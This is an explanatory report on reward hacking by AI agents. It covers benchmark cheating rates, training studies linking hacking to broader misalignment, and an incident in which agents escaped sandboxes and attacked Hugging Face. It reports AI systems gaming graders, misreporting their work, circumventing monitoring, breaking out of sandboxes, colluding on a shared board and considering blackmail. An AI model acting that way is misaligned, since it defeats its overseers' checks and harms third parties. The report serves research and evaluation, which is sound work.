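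These rates count only successful cheating. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails is scored the same as one that doesn't try, so some of the rise with capability reflects greater ability to cheat rather than greater willingness. Claude models and the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised particular tests, returned objects that compared as equal to anything, or counted how often a function had run so that it could return different outputs for the same input.

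How often the models cheated depended heavily on their instructions. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. The wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%. Letting the models hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate on those tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Opus 4.1's much less. These changes are larger than most of the differences between models, so a single rate can't capture how willing GPT-5 is to cheat.

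In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object that users would arguably want some of this behaviour, such as correcting a faulty test. Their benchmark gives an agent 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all solvable, in a folder where it can read and edit the tests. Nine problems have flawed tests that reject some valid answers or break the problem's rules. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, stored the expected answers in its program on 0.7% of the sound problems and on four of the nine flawed ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1% of the sound problems and three of the flawed ones. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but both were far more likely to cheat when an honest solution could not pass the tests.

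Claude Code submitted "heuristic" programs on a further 21% of the sound problems. Such a program might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class this as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Counting it would raise Sonnet 4's rate from about 2% to about 23%, a bigger change than most benchmarks show between successive model generations.

Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common software framework and found no clear trend in hacking over time. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they got better at solving the problems, but the researchers caution that the hacking may only have moved to tasks harder than those in their fixed set.

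### Harder versions of the same task

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested this possibility directly. It gives agents office-like technical work in four areas: processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing records scattered over many files. The tasks can be solved honestly, but they also allow shortcuts. In one task, the agent must extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file of grading data that the task never mentioned and copied the answers in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the checking script, noticed that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

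Each task has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has more data, tighter time and memory limits, and misleading extra files, and successful honest runs needed a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The available exploits stay the same. Results for six of the 13 models show the effect:

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
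| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

All 13 models hacked more on the hard tasks. Chance could explain the small increase for Opus 4.5 alone, but not the pattern across all the models. Since the exploits did not change, the most likely cause is that the hard tasks gave the models more incentive to use them. This explanation also fits a related result from Thaman, who linked tasks into chains and found that exploit rates jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent can't check for itself.

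The table also shows that capability and the propensity to exploit are only loosely related. Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, yet o3 used exploits in 11.8% of standard tasks and Opus 4.5 in none. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero from the same pretrained model, refining V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero hacked more than twenty times as often. This is only one pair, and the two models' later training differed in other ways too. But within each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model ranges, the models trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates.

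### Fewer hacks or fewer bugs?

The clearest evidence that stronger models do better comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers call the difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests the "reward hacking gap".

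All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, though never zero. The gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded) rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, but size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

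In some runs, the model plainly hacked the grader. When Codex had to build a compiler for the C programming language, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

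Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent built each feature separately, and the features failed to work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Under this report's definitions, that is a false positive caused by unfinished work, not a hack, because the agent made a real attempt at the task. Stronger models write better software, so they leave fewer bugs for weak tests to miss. SpecBench therefore gives good evidence that greater capability reduces this kind of error, but little evidence about whether stronger models are less willing to cheat.

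### When training rewards the exploit

Benchmarking finished models shows how they treat the grader, but not how they came to treat it that way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied both in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of tiny game-like environments, into text for language models. Some of these environments have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which reflects what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, an agent is supposed to complete laps of a circuit but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can collect points by stepping back and forth over one tile instead.

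Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini fell into this loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which lacks the long reasoning, did worst of the three. However, none of the models had been told the goal, so it is hard to call the loop a hack. When the researchers told the Instruct model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below the Thinking model's 48.

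They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both rewards and showed no such gap. After training in Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' competence, because a model that understands the grid finds a nearby source of reward almost at once, repeats it, and never tries a full lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

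In another environment, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The largest model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter model on both rewards, but the gap between the two rewards was about 15 points at both sizes. The 2022 experiments on reward models also found that policy size had little effect. However, all these models are tiny by current standards, and the games offer only simple exploits.

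### More elaborate cheating in 2025 and 2026

METR's report of June 2025, now mainly of historical interest, shows how much the measured rate of hacking depends on how hacks are detected. On research tasks with open-ended scores, METR first inspected o3's unusually high-scoring runs. It then examined every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacks, and found many more because many hacking attempts had failed. On other tasks, hacks did not stand out because the maximum score was 1, so METR asked another AI model to look for suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

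METR also tried changing the prompt. In figures reproduced by Rogero, the model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was also 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, 70% when it asked it not to "reward hack", and 95% when it asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The number of attempts per prompt is unknown, so the differences may be noise, but none of the requests came close to stopping the hacking.

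METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, as Rogero recounts, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. It tried several elaborate ways to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never hacked on Thaman's standard tasks. The two results concern different models and tasks, but they show that an absence of hacking on one benchmark guarantees little about another.

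In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon suite, which estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR concluded that the results were not a robust measure of what Sol could do.

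The same month, Cursor published an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of bug fixes. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Cursor sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in how coding models rank. The figure also depends on the auditor's judgement and on how easily the model could reach published solutions. But if the figure is roughly right, the model's score on this benchmark greatly overstated its ability to fix unfamiliar bugs.

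Rogero's review, published in September 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but clear evidence that they hack in more sophisticated ways. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. On frequency, Rogero contrasts ImpossibleBench and Cursor, which mostly found more hacking by stronger models, with SpecBench, which found less. Claude models were an exception to the trend in ImpossibleBench and GPT models were an exception in Cursor, so no developer's models were an exception in both. Much of the conflict with SpecBench disappears once bugs and hacks are counted separately.

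The evidence that exploits become more sophisticated as models improve is a series of cases. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had twice worked out which public benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online, and decoded them. It failed in 16 other attempts. When Qwen's developers blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried others. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in search of test answers. The trend could look steeper than it is, because newer models also get harder tasks, more tools and closer scrutiny, which gives investigators more chances to find elaborate hacks. Still, decoding an answer key requires a model to identify the test and plan several steps ahead, whereas a boat that circles for points needs no understanding of its grader.

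### Why do some of the newest models cheat so little?

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives a very different picture of the newest models. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also cites tracker rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, and several open-weight models were among the worst.

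The test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) covers gaming a score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The test used 11 environments, and agents repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

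These results show that more capable models do not always cheat more. The low rates have several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

Better training is the most natural explanation for the differences between developers, since all the models faced the same scenarios. It fits Thaman's DeepSeek comparison, in which two versions of one pretrained model behaved very differently. It also fits the decline in cheating among Claude models on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, which different teams built. But GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating five months before GPT-6.2 Sol reached 1.1% on Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have improved its training a great deal in that time, or the two tests may measure different things.

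Better graders could reduce cheating during both testing and training. A well-protected benchmark leaves models fewer exploits to use. When Thaman hardened the test environment, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how many tasks the models completed. Such protections can make every model look better, but they can't explain why one model cheats 80 times as often as another on identical scenarios. Better graders during training could explain that difference, because a model that is rarely rewarded for hacks is less likely to learn them. Outsiders can't easily test this because developers keep their training environments largely private.

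The scenarios may also be easy for stronger models. On a fixed set of ordinary tasks, a model that can do the work honestly has less to gain from a shortcut. Thaman's hard tasks show that a near-zero exploitation rate can rise when the work gets harder, so a test of the newest models needs tasks they often fail.

A fourth possibility is that models recognise the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a short, tentative study on the forum LessWrong, used a honeypot, which is an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the prompt lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

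Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test, but across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had a flawed grader but no planted trap. In the author's view, Fable 5.2 exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did and had mainly become better at avoiding honeypots.

Because such tests are expensive, the author tried only one change to the prompt, the most telling one from an earlier post, so other wordings might have a smaller or larger effect. A model told about a behavioural test may also simply take more care to follow the rules. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in technical tasks so that software can reliably identify cheating without people or AI judges. This is the most convenient kind of benchmark, but a capable model may recognise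 that the hacks are planted, which is a problem for the test.

The study of Fable 5.2 also shows how a model can mislead a human reviewer. An automatic grader flagged some of the model's runs as cheating. At first, peralice thought these were false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look showed that the flags were right and that the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the model's code. A reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have undercounted the cheating without noticing that the model was also lying.

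### What can be said of each quantity

Models get better at exploiting graders as they become more capable, though not evenly. Many recent exploits involve reading a grader's code, tracing where a benchmark came from, or getting around a blocked command, and developers want these same skills for honest work. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit EleutherAI, found that Meta's Llama models were much worse than Alibaba's Qwen models at finding exploits when asked to look for them. Even Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, during reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to search for hacks. A flawed environment that looks safe with a small model may therefore fail with a larger one, as Pan and colleagues saw in their traffic simulation.

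A model's tendency to exploit its grader depends more on its training and circumstances than on its capability. Developers have reduced this tendency in the best current models, at least under test conditions. But a model that seldom cheats alone may cheat when it works with other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had not. Developers increasingly run agents in teams, so cheating rates measured on single agents could be far too low.

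Exploits have become more sophisticated, which makes everything else about them harder to measure. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Reading a model's written reasoning helps detect exploits, but 28% of those Thaman found in models that reveal their reasoning came with no explicit rationale. Published exploit rates are therefore best read as lower bounds, especially for the strongest models.

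As models improve, they have less to gain from cheating on a fixed set of tasks because they can solve more of them. This doesn't necessarily hold in training, where developers replace mastered tasks with harder ones. A model that cheats in 1% of Gray Swan's scenarios may cheat more often in a training run that consists mostly of problems it can't yet solve.

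## What does a model learn when gaming its grader pays?

Suppose the five-row table of primes passes its tests, and the update makes programs like it more likely. The model could learn different things from this reward. It may learn a *narrow trick*, such as storing the expected outputs whenever it can see the tests. It may learn a *general habit* of working out what a grader checks and satisfying only that, which it could apply to an essay or a spreadsheet as easily as to a program. Or the training may change its behaviour well beyond graded tasks, for instance by making it more willing to deceive people or sabotage oversight. A model is *misaligned* to the extent that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend, and researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned.

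The table and its reward would look the same in every case, so researchers can't tell from the training record which of these happened. They have to test the model in situations unlike the ones it trained on. A model that has learned only the trick should behave normally when there are no visible tests. One with the general habit will look for another weakness, and a broadly misaligned model may do harm even where there is nothing to score.

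### From a trick to a habit

In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model begin writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Some of its training environments did mention a reviewer, and Anthropic concluded that the model had generalised from those. The company went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), discarding three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the behaviour again.

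A model can also pursue its grader's approval without leaving such an obvious trace. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to measure this disposition directly. They reasoned that if a model aims at whatever its grader rewards, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't reliably change those beliefs, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. So they trained models further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as if some fact about the grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

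Most of the experiments used harmless matters of programming style. A Python programmer can build a list with an ordinary loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Early trials ran into this second possibility. The researchers therefore set the two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), names the difference between the copies the "grader gap":

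$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is the use of comprehensions and ¬f the use of loops. G is the grader, D is the opposing party (here, users), and the subscripts show what each prefers. The two terms are how often the first and second copies of the model write comprehensions. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. The gap is 100 percentage points if the model always follows the grader's preference and −100 if it always follows the users'.

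To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the largest gaps pointed to the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model did.

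They then applied it to four checkpoints of o3, saved during a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies to cover three features of style, every pairing of four parties, and both directions of preference. The fourth party, an invented EU law on programming style, served as a control. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents, so that explanation is unlikely. The grader's gap rose clearly on short problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

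A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete its task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
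|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the early checkpoint believes that the grader rewards completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly double. With the same belief, the late checkpoint's odds increase about 68-fold. The researchers mostly report such changes in odds because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. A second test, in which the model is pressured to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

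By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty has come to depend on what it believes the grader rewards. When it believes the grader rewards honesty, it breaks its promise 9% of the time, down from 24% at the early checkpoint. A developer who ran an honesty test that the model recognised as one would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this disposition. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the test files. Its version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The invented documents did not mention test files, and a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change its Python style to suit a grader, so the larger gap is good evidence of a general habit. The gap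 of the other model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that Kimi had adopted hacking less thoroughly, so similar rewards can produce a stronger habit in one model than in another.

The o3 result comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model might only mean the documents failed to change its beliefs.

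*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses a related tendency of models to reason about how a task is graded or overseen. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased during capability training in o3 and newer models. A model may reason about what the grader rewards and then ignore it, but written reasoning can also understate how often models act on the grader. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of episodes and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite findings from Anthropic's documentation of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers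 suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, its training reward fell, which suggests that the model had been using that representation to score well.

Developers may find reward-seeking hard to remove by further training. They usually correct a bad shortcut by adding tasks on which it fails. But a reward-seeking model can still give correct answers, like the one that writes a correct prime counter because it expects hidden tests, and then training has nothing to penalise. If developers train against a particular kind of misconduct, the model may only learn that graders now check for it. Højmark and colleagues see early support for this worry in their previous work, where training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

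### From hacking to wider misalignment

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking could also lead to conduct with no obvious connection to a score. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the study, which trained models by reinforcement learning on coding environments with known weaknesses. The researchers taught the models about the hacks through hints in the prompt and, in some models, through synthetic documents about reward hacking. These documents had to be mixed with ordinary text until they made up about 1% of the total, or they made the model somewhat misaligned before it had hacked anything. After the models learned to hack, they pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and reasoned about harmful goals.

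Jose and Stastny independently reproduced the central result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers and told the model about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. After only 24 steps of training, the model was hacking nearly all the time in the runs where it had discovered hacking.

The researchers tested for misalignment in settings unrelated to programming. An AI auditor put the model through 101 scenarios, and an AI judge scored it on eight kinds of misbehaviour. In another test, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system that would detect misalignment. In a third, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague for breaking securities law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Averaged over all these measures,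 misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to.

That comparison alone leaves some doubt, because the runs that never hacked might have differed in other ways. A better control used the same environment with its weaknesses fixed. Models trained on it also ended up less misaligned than the models that hacked, so reinforcement learning on code is unlikely to be the cause in itself.

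Learning to cheat on programming tests can make a model more willing to frame a colleague. The most common explanation is that the model already associates the two. In the text it first learned from, people who cheat are often untrustworthy in other ways, and training that strengthens one part of this pattern may strengthen the rest. The best evidence is that the effect depends on how the prompt presents hacking during training. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the Llama models still hacked but became hardly more misaligned than models that had never learned to hack.

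Changing the model's stated opinions did not have the same effect. Jose and Stastny trained another version on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This version spoke well of hacking and held to that view in debate. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than the ordinary hackers. Its four runs had average scores of 0.37 to 0.55, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs. If the documents had made no difference, these four runs would have had the four highest scores only 1 time in 126. Asking a model what it thinks of hacking is therefore a bad way to predict how learning to hack will affect it.

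Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and it had help finding the hacks. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 came closer to current practice. Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own environments. For each environment, either a model had hacked it during at least one real training run or Anthropic had found it hackable in a review.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to get them. In Anthropic's simulations, which borrowed elements of real security incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack the systems of its developer and other companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. When safety monitoring prevented it from cheating on a task, it repeatedly tried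 to get around the monitoring.

Most of these actions were still ways to raise a score, so they could come from a general habit of seeking reward without limits, with no separate goal of doing harm. The Llama models that framed a colleague are harder to explain this way, because that scenario offered no reward for completing a task. The distinction affects a developer's choice of remedy more than the size of the danger, because a model that seeks only high scores will still do serious damage if that is the easiest way to get them.

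Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before the extra training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most informative part of the experiment because it makes the training on hackable environments the likely cause of the misbehavior.

Another language model simulated the computer in these tests and invented the result of every command, so no real system was at risk. A capable model might notice this and act more freely than it otherwise would. That can't explain the difference between the models, since they all faced the same simulations, but it makes the absolute level of danger hard to judge. The training was also artificial, because Anthropic deliberately gathered environments that its reviewers try to keep out of production. The experiment therefore tests what the reviewers are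 guarding against, but it doesn't establish how many such environments a normal training run can contain before the model changes in the same way.

### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened on real systems in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of their behaviour to reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. One of these runs produced the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

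Some of the training tasks were impossible by accident. In one from early May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on the internet, but it had no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent reasoned for a long time and then tried, unsuccessfully, to force its way out through a service it could reach. Other agents had more success. One had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the hidden original into its answer, and earned a reward. Another had to give a post on a mock social media site a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time, and also earned a reward. In both cases the grader evidently scored the result without checking how the agent had reached it.

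OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from its training runs for more examples. It found that this kind of probing had become more frequent during a run that contributed to the research model. In rare cases, agents that were supposed to work alone had also learned to leave each other messages, and the more serious forms of this communication became much more common as training went on.

ExploitGym, the test the models were taking in July, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on a message board the agents improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when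 OpenAI let them reason for longer. A persistent agent that had an impossible task and no accepted way to give up had little left to try except cheating.

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the evidence. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at the company and examined about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

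The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes the attempt to look up solutions as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then attacked Hugging Face, largely because they hoped to find clues about that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so agents that already had their flags could have submitted them and received full marks.

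OpenAI agrees on this last point and calls the effort a failed attempt at metagaming. The effort also clearly fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking, because the agents acted on a belief about the grader, though a false one.

Reward-seeking explains only part of what the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gather information that might help others cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI suspects that this inclination carried over from training in which agents cooperate through an official tool. Vaid's experiments, in which agents took up cheating after seeing a teammate get away with it, suggest that the board itself would have encouraged more cheating. A few agents called the activity unethical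 and refused to take part.

The model's behavior also depended on the setting. OpenAI afterwards built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the company's public products. The model still retained what it had learned in training, but showed it mainly under research conditions, with long reasoning and minimal instructions. Safety tests under production conditions could easily have missed it.

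The accounts also give different figures for the impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, well above the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible reason is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. A model could then get credit for an impossible task by another route, and past successes would make fewer tasks look impossible than really were.

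The independent investigation can't confirm OpenAI's explanation of where the behaviour came from, because events in training were outside its scope. The investigators had no access to the research model and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents. The evidence linking training to the attack therefore comes from OpenAI's own review, which found that probing earned rewards and became more common, and that the finished model also did it in a test. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident, but concludes only that the rewards may have contributed. A firmer conclusion would require comparing the model with a copy trained without the flawed tasks. Anthropic's experiment included such a comparison, though only with simulated systems, and its result makes OpenAI's explanation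 considerably more plausible.

### Other causes

In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were partly to blame. It had found that environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, but it stressed that they are not the only cause of such behaviour or of these incidents.

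Anthropic's later assessment supports that caution. It identified two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning. The recklessness was a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, which resembles what the 80 hackable environments produced. As an example of the biased reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. If the graders had been rewarding it directly, one would expect it to become more frequent as training went on, but it didn't, although it did appear in training episodes. This counts against reward hacking as a complete explanation, but it leaves open where the recklessness came from.

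Anthropic reports that training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking, and that adding more of them made biased reasoning less common on a test not used in the training. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

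None of Anthropic's checks before release had revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

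## How are tests and automatic checkers gamed, and how are they hardened?

The grader that rewarded one of OpenAI's agents for breaking into a mock social media site evidently checked only the site's final state. Graders that run code or compare answers often miss things in this way, because a program checks only what its author wrote down. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, sorts the failures it found in its own evaluations into two groups. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains an answer it should have worked out. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Both also happen in training, where each success also earns a reward.

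### Too few tests

Tests that cover too few cases let through programs with unintentional bugs, as well as programs that just store the expected answers. The prime-counting tests use five values (10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000), none of which is prime. A program that counts the primes up to and including n, when the task asks for those below n, therefore passes all five. At n = 7 it returns 4 instead of 3.

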